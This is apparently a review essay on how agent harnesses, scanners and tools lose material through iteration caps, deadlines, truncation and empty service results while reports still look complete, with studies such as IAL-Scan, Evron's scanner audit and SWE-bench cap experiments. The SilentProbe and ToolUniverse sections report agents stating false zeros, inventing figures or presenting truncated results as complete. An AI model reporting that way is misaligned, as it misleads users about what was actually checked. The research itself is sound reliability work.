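Strands Agents checks its turn and token limits before each new turn and lets the tools from the previous turn finish, so the history stays usable and the developer can call the agent again with a larger budget. The counters reset with each call, which makes it easy to continue a truncated review, but an outer program that restarts the agent needs its own cap.

Atoti's deadline covers a whole question, including all retries. The software checks it before every tool call and every further model call but does not interrupt a model request already in progress, so ActiveViam gives the real maximum as the deadline plus one provider call. For OpenAI's models, a separate timeout limits that call to 60 seconds by default. A tool already running when the deadline passes presumably adds its own time. Setting the deadline to zero turns it off.

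ActiveViam also says that a deadline alone is a poor way to stop a stuck agent, because an agent prompted to retry a failing tool until it works may make hundreds of model calls before time runs out. Atoti therefore refuses a tool call after too many identical ones in a row. It also limits the total number of failures, since a model that varies its arguments each time would avoid the first guard. All of these guards apply to the chat, but Atoti's Auto-Explain feature calls the model directly, outside the tool loop, so only the provider's timeouts and retry limits apply to it.

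### When the platform ends the run

If the hosting platform kills the process, the caller receives none of the return values in the table, and at most the platform's own error. Suppose the review with a cap of 50 iterations and no deadline runs on AWS Lambda, which has a 15-minute limit. At 15 seconds per iteration, the review reaches the cap after 12.5 minutes. At 65 seconds per iteration, Lambda stops it during the fourteenth iteration, after the agent has listed the files and read 24 of them.

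When the process ends, only data that the harness has already sent or saved outside it survives. LangGraph can stream the agent's state after every super-step, and a separate program that receives the stream keeps the last version. LangGraph can also save checkpoints from which a later run can resume. pawel-twardziak's example uses `MemorySaver`, which keeps checkpoints in the memory of the running process, so they survive an exception that the program catches but are lost when the process ends. To keep them longer, the developer needs a database or a file on storage that outlives the machine.

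A recovered state can also be misleading. As pawel-twardziak points out, it holds all the messages up to the interruption but not the structured final answer, because the model never reached the turn that produces one. A program that treats a missing answer as an empty list of findings would report an interrupted review as clean.

If a gateway between the user and the agent times out and drops the connection, the agent may keep working with nobody left to receive the result. Strands Agents lists client disconnects among the reasons to call `cancel()`.

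### Loops that no limit covers

Some loops have no limit, even in projects that use a framework with caps. Hou and colleagues call this defect an infinite agentic loop, and they built IAL-Scan, the scanner mentioned earlier, to find it. In such a loop, a path through the agent's code leads back to its start, each pass makes a costly call or enlarges the stored history, and no effective bound forces it to stop. A loop that meets this definition can still end every time in practice if the model always happens to finish.

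IAL-Scan analyzes source code without running the agents. It first translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, exits and limits, because the eight frameworks it supports express these in different ways. It then builds a graph from this description and looks for cycles, which are groups of steps that can lead execution back to where it began. It keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it from a normal starting point and it involves agent actions, costly calls or growing data.

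IAL-Scan next checks whether a bound covers the cycle. The bound has to apply to whatever decides whether the cycle repeats, or to a part of the program that contains the whole cycle, so having a number called `max_turns` somewhere in the project is not enough. IAL-Scan accepts bounds it can verify, framework default limits, and limits that depend on the project's configuration. It treats a cycle as uncovered if the bound is missing, weak, switched off, ineffective or avoidable. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main test, then filters out doubtful cases, and two of the paper's authors reviewed what remained.

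Their main example is a wrapper in Bisheng, an open-source project, that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. The wrapper keeps calling the model as long as the model's reply ends with a tool request. If the request is for a web search, the wrapper adds it to the history and sends the longer history back. If the request is for any other tool, the code leaves an inner loop without adding anything, and the outer loop sends the same messages again. The wrapper has no cap on calls and no timeout.

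The rest of the program treats the wrapper as a single model call. An agent with a cap of 15 iterations would count everything inside the wrapper as part of one iteration, so a loop there would never reach the cap. LangGraph's limit also misses such loops because it counts super-steps, not the passes of a loop within one. This may help explain why projects built with LangGraph account for 23 of the confirmed loops despite its default limit.

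The 6,549 projects in the scan contain 33.4 million lines of Python code. IAL-Scan found 340 candidate cycles in 264 of them, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. The 68 loops that the reviewers confirmed, in 47 projects, give a precision of 91.9 per cent. In the six false alarms, a bound did exist, but in a place or form that the program could not resolve, such as a counter outside the loop. The confirmed loops fall into six patterns:

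| Pattern | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that restart, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

The most common pattern is retry code meant to make an agent more reliable. In LiteRAG, a planner prompts the model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse the reply. It ignores parsing errors, starts again if it rejects the plan, and has no cap on attempts. When a reply is empty, an assistant published by NVIDIA prompts the model to "Respond with a real output", adds that request to the history and tries again, also without a cap. Both loops end quickly if the model gives usable replies. But an input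 that produces one unusable reply may well produce many, and then nothing in the loop stops it.

Sixty-five of the 68 loops could run up the cost of model calls and tie up the model service, and 19 could fill the context window. A file review stuck in such a loop would probably never deliver a report, or the platform would kill it. A program that handles the failure badly can turn either failure into a clean report.

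Hou and colleagues also ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the 264 projects with candidate cycles, for up to 180 seconds each. Codex found 50 of the 68 loops, but it timed out or hit an error in 75 projects. A simpler method, which sent files to the model one at a time, found 23. To save money, the researchers limited this method to 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file, so it read only 12,958 of the 34,634 files, and 9,233 of those in full. The results therefore don't show how many of the missed loops were in code these methods had read and how many were in code they never reached. The comparison also favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 loops are the ones it had found. The researchers checked 239 places that only the other two methods had flagged and confirmed 7 more loops.

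The 68 loops do not show how common the problem is among agents in general, because the projects are all public Python code with at least one star on GitHub, built with one of eight frameworks. Many commercial agents are neither public nor built this way. The result also varies: in three runs on the same candidates, the language model's filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the known loops. So even for these projects, 47 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many contain such a loop.

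It is also a count of places in code and doesn't measure how often runs fail there. The reviewers judged only whether a loop could continue without a bound, so a loop can be counted even if it never has. The scan also doesn't look for runs that end incomplete without reporting it. A project that caps runs at 15 iterations and asks the model for a final answer at the limit would pass.

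## How cut results come to look complete in scanners and tools

Hou and colleagues looked for loops that may never end. To find runs that lose material and still look complete, an auditor has to trace the material through the harness and check whether the user learns that some of it is missing. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, did this for 12 open-source security scanners that use language models, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco and Visa. The paper identifies 13 kinds of places where a real vulnerability can be lost, before or after the code reaches the model. OpenAnt and raptor supply the most examples because Evron maintains them and examined them most closely.

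Evron read each scanner's source code at one fixed version. If a loss depended on runtime behavior, Evron usually ran only the relevant stage, without the model, on a planted input. Evron then inspected everything the scanner delivers to its user.

### When a loss counts as silent

A report may have no findings because the code is clean, because the model read the vulnerable code but missed the vulnerability, because the vulnerable code never reached the model, or because a later step removed the finding. According to Evron, the report usually looks the same in all of these cases, although the remedies differ. A better model may find a vulnerability that a weaker one missed, but only if it receives the vulnerable code.

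Evron counts a loss as silent unless a notice of it meets two conditions. First, the notice has to appear in something the user receives: the report, the comment on a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the program's exit status, or a file that the documentation names as an output of the scan. Console messages, logs and internal files do not count. Second, the notice has to name the lost item, or give a count of skipped items that rose because of the loss and that the user can tie to the item. A smaller total is not enough, because a user who reads "7 files" cannot know that there were 8.

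| Loss | What the user receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's scanner excludes test folders | A count for the excluded folder, in the report | Disclosed |
| Anthropic's scanner drops findings in documentation files | The full finding in a results file, but not in the pull-request comment | Disclosed |
| OpenAnt ignores a file whose name has no extension, such as ".py" | A total that is one lower; the notice goes only to the console | Silent |
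| Cisco's scanner ignores such a file | Nothing | Silent |

By this test, "No issues found in 54 files" is not disclosure, because the reader can't tell that 46 others exist. Adding "46 files not opened" would probably be enough, unless that number also included files left out for other reasons. OpenAnt's analysis of PHP code failed on this point because it gave one count for functions removed for any reason, so a user could not connect the count to the function that mattered.

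The test is lenient in accepting a count in a results file even if the user reads only the pull-request comment, so some of the losses that Evron classes as disclosed will still mislead people.

### Scan limits and unreadable replies

One of the 13 classes covers scan limits. OpenAnt has an option that sorts the code by a priority score, analyses only the top items and drops the rest without notice. If the limit were 54 and there were 100 pieces of code, the report would not mention the other 46. Sorting by priority is sensible when only some of the code can be analysed, but the person reading the report often didn't set the limit.

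Even without this option, OpenAnt's static stages remove 96.4 per cent of functions before any model runs, and OpenAnt reports only some of these removals. Its coverage figure therefore depends heavily on whether the total includes every function in the repository or only those left after filtering.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests on GitHub, fetches only the first page of the list of changed files, and GitHub returns at most 100 files per page. The tool fetches the full text of the changes separately, so the model normally still reviews the remaining files. They drop out of the model's instructions only when the prompt is too long and the tool switches to a fallback mode. Evron therefore calls this a conditional gap and not a clean silent drop. A change to more than 100 files is also more likely to make the prompt too long, so the two conditions may well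 coincide. Still, OpenAnt is the only one of the 12 scanners in which Evron found a scan limit that is silent in normal use.

Three other scanners turned unreadable model replies into clean results. Rivian's ai-sast accepted a vulnerability only if the model's reply began with "TRUE". An academic tool called iris expected JSON and replaced any reply it could not parse with an empty result. RepoAudit looked for a line marked "Answer:" and treated a reply without one as "no vulnerability". An output limit can trigger this failure by cutting off a JSON reply before the closing bracket. The reply then no longer parses, and a list of vulnerabilities becomes an empty one.

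A scanner can also reuse an old result. VulnHunter, Capital One's tool for scanning many repositories in a batch, has a resume option that skips any repository whose results file is larger than 100 bytes. Evron is concerned that the code may have changed since the first scan. A truncated first scan that left a file above that size would presumably also count as finished, so the resume option might skip repositories that need another run.

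Evron informed the maintainers of all 12 scanners before publication, and several responded. The maintainers of OpenAnt and raptor have since fixed the problems, and Rivian confirmed fixes too, so the descriptions above apply to the versions that Evron studied. The audit also covered agent instructions for the code scanner Semgrep from Trail of Bits, a security company. Trail of Bits requires agents to report rule sets that failed or did not run, but this does not cover the gap Evron found, which was in the reporting of skipped files. Semgrep skips some folders by default, and the report gave only the number of files scanned.

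All of these losses can happen without an attacker, but someone who wants to hide a vulnerability can also exploit a limit that the scanner does not report.

### Tool results cut before the model reads them

The harness can also shorten a long tool result inside the loop. The tool-call log then shows that the agent opened the file, even though the model received only part of it.

In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this in their own agent. The agent looks for the causes of computer faults in Linux kernel traces, which are detailed records of what the operating system did. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, or about a third. The largest prompt in any run filled only 5.75 per cent of the model's context window, so space was not the problem.

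The harness used a prefix cut, which keeps the start of the text up to a fixed length (6,000 characters here) and deletes the rest. The results were in JSON with the fields always in the same order, so the cut always removed the same fields. A row-aware cut instead removes whole records and keeps every field. In simplified form:

```
full result      {"started": ["a", "b", "c"], "running": ["d", "e", "f"]}
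prefix cut       {"started": ["a", "b", "c"], "runn
row-aware cut    {"started": ["a", "b"], "running": ["d", "e"]}
```

The prefix cut drops the second list and leaves text that a program can no longer parse. In the cut results, one field reached the model in only 4.7 per cent of 742 calls, while another reached it in 99.3 per cent. Sehgal and colleagues also replayed 864 recorded results through both methods, and found that the prefix cut broke every result over the limit while the row-aware cut broke none.

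In a trace from a real deployment, a prefix cut shortened a tool result from 33,370 characters to 6,000. The model received 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which held the evidence of the fault. Any cut to 6,000 characters would remove most of this result. A row-aware cut spreads the loss across the fields, so the model at least sees that the second list exists, but it may still remove the one record that matters.

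The agent's accuracy followed the same pattern. It identified 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early list, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the late one. This is only a correlation, because the two kinds of fault may also differ in difficulty. Sehgal and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they changed only the cut:

| Condition (15 runs each) | Correct | Median tool calls | Median computations |
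|---|---|---|---|
| Row-aware cut | 14 | 53 | 18 |
| Prefix cut | 15 | 68 | 32 |
| Prefix cut, fields in reverse order | 15 | 76 | 36 |

Reversing the fields removed the culprit from every list the model received. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, accuracy didn't fall, because the culprit was the busiest process in the trace and appeared near the top of other tables that the agent made. But the agent needed 43 per cent more tool calls to make up for the missing data, so in a run with an iteration cap it would probably reach the cap sooner.

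The agent has no such workaround when the faulty service is inconspicuous. On the trace from the real deployment, the agent named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and in 0 of 5 with the prefix cut. These are too few runs to be conclusive, and Sehgal and colleagues leave open how much of the difference in accuracy the cut causes.

Their harness also lost material to a turn limit. It divides an investigation among several workers, each with its own limit, and a separate phase writes the verdict from what they hand over. In a campaign with 554 workers, 51 per cent stopped at exactly the limit. Ninety-eight of the 554 handed over nothing, and the next phase could not distinguish them from workers that had searched and found nothing. Sehgal and colleagues do not report how many of the 98 had also run out of turns.

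Sehgal and colleagues examined current versions of seven other frameworks and found two general-purpose functions that cut results by position. The one in LangChain's core package keeps only the first 500 characters, and the one in smolagents deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000 characters. Three frameworks do not cut tool results at all, so only the context window limits their length. Only one component, which runs shell commands, cut by whole lines and disclosed the cut. Some harnesses save long results to a file instead, but *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) found that three GPT models left the file unopened 42 to 60 per cent of the time.

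### Empty and partial results from outside services

A search can return nothing because nothing matches or because the service could not interpret the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results, and the same search with "vice_president" returned none. Both responses carried the status code for success. When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored that filter and returned 160,884 results, the same number as without the filter.

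To see what users would hear, Li and colleagues gave ordinary questions to 12 models and ran the full loop for up to four turns. Most of the questions used everyday terms that the service did not recognise. Of 192 loops, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. A separate model then classified the answers:

- In 41 per cent of the 94 loops, the agent told the user that no such people existed or gave zero as the answer. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies."
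- In 28 per cent, the agent did so without any hedge. Most of the answers overall did contain some caution.
- In 12 per cent, the agent invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers, that the service had not returned.

Only 11 of the 94 agents tried another value before answering, and none of them recovered. More turns would probably not have helped. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service listed these people under "it". One agent removed the filter and received 42,619,384 rows.

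The cause here is a mismatch in vocabulary rather than a limit, but the effect on the report is similar. The agent has searched none of the relevant records, and the user may read the result as a finding about the world. The fix also belongs in the tool. Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Excluding requests that the services interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule written only in prose failed silently. In a separate test with the 12 models, adding the list of permitted values to the tool's machine-readable description reduced failures on one parameter from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

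The authors disclose a competing interest: they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the vendors. They also chose questions they expected to fail, so the 94 empty results are weak evidence of how often agents meet this problem in ordinary use.

Scientific databases can also return cut results that look complete. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited part of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools that agents can call. They count a failure as silent if the call appears to succeed, the result is insufficient for the task, and neither the agent nor the user receives adequate notice. For instance, a database may return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then presents them as "the records".

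A language model first compared each database's documentation with its programming interface (API) and its wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. The model listed places where information might go missing, and an agent then ran queries to test each one. Two authors checked 198 test cases across 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, so most failures arose before the results reached the model. The most common problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times.

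In one case, a microscopy archive's API capped its results and the agent presented the capped list as complete. Singh and colleagues add that the agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be truncated. They give no rate for this qualitative observation.

The 91 failures also do not show that 46 per cent of calls fail, because each test case began as a suspected failure and the paper describes its choice of databases inconsistently, once as random and once as based on documented problems.

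### The wording of a tool result

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested whether an agent that knew a result was incomplete would tell the user. The agent was a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York, which holds 4,772 documents dated 1920. The assistant's search tool fetched at most 20 documents and began its result with "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had "Searched the FULL text" of a document when it had read only the first 1,000,000 characters. In one document, a search term first appeared at character 1,000,072, so the tool reported that the term was absent.

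Jeffries wrote two versions of the text for each of 40 tool results. One left out a key fact, and the other stated it, for example with "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, answered each question five times with each version, for a total of 1,200 runs. Two models graded the answers against lists of forbidden claims that Jeffries had drawn up in advance, and a human decided where they disagreed. The main results come from 32 of the 40 cases:

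| Fact left out of the tool result | Unsupported claims without it | Unsupported claims with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The 62 per cent for result totals probably underestimates how often readers would be misled. The grading rules allowed "the search found 20 documents", which is accurate but which many users would take for the total. The agents' use of identifiers barely improved because they kept using document numbers as scan numbers, even when the text labelled the document numbers correctly.

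Having a second model check the answer did not help much either. Jeffries gave verifier models a false answer with the tool result and asked whether the result supported the answer. For the first three kinds of missing fact, the verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts when the fact was missing and rejected it in all 90 when the fact was present. In another test, on 46 false answers that agents had written, the verifiers accepted 98 per cent when they judged correctness from the tool result alone and none when they also received the missing facts.

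This weakens a safeguard suggested earlier, the final check that every file in scope has been opened. Suppose the tool that lists the files in the example repository stops after 54 names without notice. The agent opens all 54, and a check that compares opened files with listed files passes. A verifier that sees only the tool results would also have good reason to call the review complete.

The experiment has limits. Jeffries chose the cases from known faults in a single system, and each agent received one tool result and had to answer without searching further. The fuller wording also contained instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so disclosure alone does not explain the improvement. Using a coding agent, Jeffries found a similar fault in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, where a tool reported a message as not found when it was older than the part of the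 history the tool had searched. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a fix.

### How older scanners handle their limits

Scanners without language models have had the same problem for years. ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, limits the size of the files it scans, how much data it scans per file and how deeply it unpacks archives. It later added a time limit, two minutes by default, because someone could block the scanner with files that take very long to scan.

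ClamAV can flag files that exceed a limit, using a setting called `AlertExceedsMax`. According to the manual text in ClamAV's *Rename Heuristics.Email.ExceedsMax alerts*, the setting is off by default, and when it is on, ClamAV flags such files with a name beginning "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". When it is off, scanning stops at the limit and ClamAV marks the file as "OK", according to a software packager's patch to a ClamAV manual page on Open Build Service. This is worse than leaving the file out of the report, because the user sees "OK" for a file that ClamAV has not fully scanned.

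Switching the setting on creates the opposite problem. The packager warns that the resulting "FOUND" message does not imply an infection and that other software has to allow for this. In December 2025, a user on ClamAV's mailing list posted a scan that had exceeded both the size limit and the time limit. Its summary read "Infected files: 1", and the alert named only the size limit. Snyder, a ClamAV developer, explained in a reply, *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, that ClamAV reports one of the alerts in such a case. Depending on the setting, a file that ClamAV could not finish scanning therefore appears as clean or as infected, though the scan has not established either.

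For some users, a false alarm is better than a false clean result. The British government's website GOV.UK scans uploaded files before it publishes them. *Local virus scanning with ClamAV*, a page in its developer documentation, describes an upload that exceeded a limit and raised an "InfectedFile" error, and recommends raising the limits. The error stops an unscanned file from passing as clean and shows the developers that their limits are too low.

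Semgrep, which searches source code for patterns that indicate defects, skips files in a similar way. By default, it ignores files larger than 1 MB. It allows each rule five seconds for matching and stops scanning a file after three rules have timed out. Minified JavaScript, which is compressed into very long lines, is especially slow to scan and so more likely to time out. Semgrep suggests that users with slow scans lower the size limit, which speeds up the scan partly by skipping more code.

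A build server often checks only the exit code. By default, Semgrep returns 0 whenever a scan completes, even if it has findings, and users need an extra option to make it return 1 in that case. A scan that skips an oversized file can presumably still complete, so the exit code would not show that the file was skipped. AI scanners built on Semgrep inherit such defaults unless their developers override them, as Evron found with the folders Semgrep ignores.

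### Mechanisms and frequency

Audits like these can show that a loss is possible, where it happens and whether the user would learn of it. That is often enough for a developer who wants to fix a particular harness. The audits can't show how often people receive a misleading report, because that depends on what people scan, which limits they set and how often the missing part contains something important. Evron did not measure frequency and chose the 12 scanners as illustrations. If we count only silent losses, six of the 13 classes have just one scanner as an example, and three more have two.

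The few available rates also differ widely. Sehgal and colleagues found cuts in 34 per cent of tool results, whereas in the coding-agent runs Kumar and Pandey analysed, fewer than one per cent of tool results carried a marker for missing text. The figures come from different harnesses and tasks, and they measure slightly different things, because counting markers misses cuts that left none. Sehgal and colleagues also point out that an ordinary run log usually records what the harness delivered to the model, not what the tool produced, so a researcher who has only the log cannot see what was lost.

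## Experiments that vary the limit

An audit can show where a harness loses material, but to measure how much a limit hurts performance, researchers have to change the limit while keeping the model and the tasks the same. Most such experiments use programming tasks, because a computer can score the results. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code and solves the task if the edited code passes tests that the agent never saw. These experiments therefore measure the share of tasks solved, which is different from coverage, because an agent can fix a bug after reading three files of a very large project.

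### Where a higher cap stops helping

Rozière, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *Devstral*, tested three iteration caps on Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral AI and All Hands AI built for coding agents. It solved 36.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with a cap of 30 iterations and 46.8 per cent, or 50 more tasks, with a cap of 50. Raising the cap to 100 left the score at 46.8 per cent. Rozière and colleagues conclude that the model typically either solves a problem within 50 iterations or meets a difficulty that more iterations can't overcome.

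The agent had up to three attempts at each task, and the cap applied to each attempt, so a "cap of 30" allowed up to 90 iterations per task. The results don't include how many runs reached each cap. If very few runs went past 50 iterations, the equal scores are weak evidence of what long runs can achieve.

In a separate test, each attempt had a cap of 100 iterations. At the least random setting, the model solved 43.2 per cent of tasks with one attempt, 54.6 per cent with two and 62.0 per cent with four, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. For this model, starting again solved more tasks than continuing for longer, although a user with four different repairs still has to work out which one is right.

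Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, found that scores levelled off at a much higher cap on larger tasks. Their agents received an empty folder and a written specification, 18,800 tokens long on average, and had to write a complete Python library. The score was the share of the original library's tests that the new version passed, averaged over 104 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores rose steadily as the cap went from 50 to 200 turns and only marginally after that.

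Without a cap, the same model took 182 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 64. A cap of 200 would therefore probably still cut short more than a quarter of the runs, and the turns it removed apparently added little. The scoring may partly explain this, since a library that is 90 per cent finished can still pass many of its tests, whereas a SWE-bench task counts as solved or unsolved.

The two experiments differ in both model and task, so they don't show which difference moved the plateau from 50 turns to 200. Either way, a developer can't assume a cap that worked for one agent will suit another.

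In *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of further attempts as well as the benefits. Their benchmark, Build-bench, asks an agent to repair 268 software packages that build on one type of processor but fail to build on another. They call a whole repair attempt of up to 20 tool calls an "iteration". After each one, the agent receives the new error log and can try again. To choose a limit, they gave the model Qwen3-max between one and five attempts.

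In the larger group of 163 packages, the success rate rose from 6.1 per cent with one attempt to 17.2 per cent with three. Three attempts repaired 28 of the 31 packages that five attempts did (90.3 per cent). The fourth and fifth attempts raised average token use from 505,000 to 991,000 per package and average time from 36 to 61 minutes. The first three attempts therefore used about 2.9 million tokens for each package repaired, and the next two used about 26 million for each additional one.

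Zhao and colleagues then set a limit of three attempts for every model. The success rates below are for the same 163 packages:

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.8% | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.3% | 20.3% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-max | 6.1% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 8.0% |

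GPT-5 gained 11.7 percentage points from the second attempt and 14.7 from the third, so it was still improving when it reached the limit. A limit chosen where one model levels off can stop another that is still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing because it typically edited files only in the first attempt. In later attempts it looked at the files and uploaded the package again.

An early flat stretch can also be misleading. In the other group, which had 105 packages, Qwen3-max had repaired one package after the first attempt, one after the second, and six after the third. A researcher who stopped at two attempts would have concluded that more attempts didn't help.

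Zhao and colleagues also consider the limit of 20 tool calls per attempt high enough, because Qwen3-max used between 15.2 and 18.7 on average. But an average can't show how often the limit stopped an attempt. If the limit stopped half of the attempts at 20 calls and the other half ended at 14, the average would still be only 17. They also report that in some failed repairs, the agent repeated tool calls until it reached the limit. The share of attempts that ended at the limit would be more informative.

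### Which runs a cap cuts

A cap stops the longest runs rather than a random selection, and those runs may differ from the rest in whatever the researcher is studying.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran into this problem while studying how the description of a task affects its cost. An agent using Kimi K3 worked on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with 12 descriptions ranging from a full specification with requirements and worked examples to a short user story that says only what someone needs and why. The agent attempted each description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for a total of 2,700 runs.

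Smékal first capped the runs at 60 turns. Agents with sparse descriptions needed more turns, so the cap stopped them more often. Smékal then repeated all 112 runs that the cap had stopped, this time with a cap of 120 turns, and 108 completed.

Statisticians call this censoring. When a run stops at 60 turns, the researcher knows that it needed more than 60 but not how many more. Suppose that three runs with a detailed description need 30, 40 and 50 turns, and three with a sparse description need 40, 50 and 90. A cap of 60 stops only the last of these. The sparse description really takes 50 per cent more turns, but the apparent difference depends on how the researcher handles the stopped run:

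| Treatment of the stopped run | Mean, detailed | Mean, sparse | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, so the run finishes | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Count it as 60 turns | 40 | 50 | 25% |
| Leave it out | 40 | 45 | 12.5% |

The sparse description only makes the agent slower, but if the researcher counts the stopped run as a failure, the description also appears to lower the success rate from three out of three to two out of three.

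In Smékal's experiment, cutting a full specification down to a user story raised the number of turns by 16.4 per cent and the cost by 29.7 per cent, but had no measurable effect on the share of tasks solved. On one of the five tasks, the cost rose by 115 per cent. With the original cap, Smékal would probably have underestimated the extra turns and cost, and might have reported a drop in success that the cap had caused.

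Repeating only the stopped runs doesn't remove the bias completely. The repeats started from scratch, and runs of the same task vary in length by chance. A run that would have needed 90 turns may be replaced by one that needs only 50, while runs that happened to be short are not repeated. The average for sparse descriptions may therefore still be slightly too low, but the remaining error is probably small because the cap had affected only about 4 per cent of the runs.

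A developer who tests an agent with careful instructions and sets the cap just above the longest test run may find that users' one-line requests exceed it. The increase in turns was largest at the lowest thinking effort, where removing the worked examples from the specification added 20.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent at the highest. These figures come from one model and five tasks, so they may be quite different for other models or tasks.

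In a file review, a cap mainly affects large repositories. The 52-turn cap is just enough for the example repository of 100 files, but it lets the same agent read only half of a repository with 200. A study that leaves out runs that hit the cap, as Kumar and Pandey's cost analysis did, would leave out the larger repository here.

### The price of a stopping rule

A cap ends the run whether or not the work is finished. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared a cap with stopping rules that take the state of the work into account. They collected about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. For most runs, they then replayed the agent's commands without calling the model, saved the patch (the agent's changes to the code so far) after each command, and scored these intermediate patches with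 the hidden tests.

A rule that only ends a run early can't affect anything that happened before it did so. The researchers can therefore look up which patch the rule would have submitted and what the run had cost by then. They calculate the cost as follows, in units of one uncached input token:

```
cost  =  U  +  0.1 × C  +  4 × O

U = input tokens that the provider processes anew
C = input tokens that come from the cache
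O = output tokens
```

The method relies on an accurate record. The reconstructed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't prove that every intermediate patch was reconstructed correctly.

Comparing a rule with the full version of the same run also removes most of the chance variation. On one set of tasks, detecting a change of two percentage points would take 56 tasks this way and about 1,200 with separate runs. SWE-bench Verified has fewer than 600 tasks, so an experiment that runs each cap separately, as Rozière and colleagues did, could easily miss a difference of one or two points between 50 and 100 iterations.

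The cap in the comparison comes from Gao and Peng (2026), who let an agent run without restriction and then set the cap at the 75th percentile of run lengths, so that a quarter of the runs exceeded it. Yang and colleagues found that this cap cut costs by 13 to 21 per cent on five sets of runs by Qwen3.6-27B, and lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points.

Most of this loss was avoidable. In Gao and Peng's version, a run that reaches the cap ends. If the harness instead submits the current patch, the saving is the same and the loss is at most 4.3 points. Many of the long runs evidently had a working patch when the cap stopped them. This supports developers who want to keep partial results when a run reaches a limit. However, a partial patch is easier to check than a partial review, because a developer can run tests on it.

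Gao and Peng also proposed a flexible cap, under which the agent gets extra turns and a message telling it about them. Yang and colleagues couldn't estimate the cost of this version from recorded runs because the message would change what the agent does next.

The alternative rules depend on the agent's own tests. Coding agents often run a project's existing tests to check their work, and many continue after these have passed. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average after its first successful test run. These accounted for 42 per cent of the cost of such runs, and in at least 80 per cent of them the agent then submitted the patch it already had. One rule submits the patch the first time the tests pass. A more cautious one waits until they have passed twice on the same patch. The cautious rule gave these results for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent:

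| Runs | Number | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs used to design the rules | 712 | 17.5% | +0.7 |
| Fresh tasks from the same projects | 230 | 23.1% | −1.7 |
| Tasks from seven other projects | 156 | 17.6% | −1.3 |
| New runs of the last two sets | 386 | 22.8% | −1.0 |

The cautious rule didn't seem to reduce quality on the runs the researchers had used to design it, but it lost between one and two points on fresh tasks. The rule that stops at the first pass had a larger drop, from a gain of 0.4 points on the design runs to a loss of 3.9 on the fresh tasks. Before the final test of the cautious rule, the researchers had decided to accept a loss of up to two points. The measured loss was one point, but the uncertainty was too large to exclude a loss above two, so they don't claim that the rule preserves quality.

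An earlier version of that analysis showed no loss. The scoring program had missed changes that the agent had already staged (marked for saving in version control), so it treated some patches as empty. Several scanners in Evron's audit also treated missing data as an empty result. The figures for Gao and Peng's cap still use the older scoring, so comparisons with the table are only approximate.

### Why the same rule costs more in one harness

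Yang and colleagues break the loss down into three factors:

```
change in share solved  =  − r × u × d

r = share of runs in which the rule stops the agent
u = share of those in which the agent would later have changed the patch
d = share of those changes that repair the patch, minus the share that break it
```

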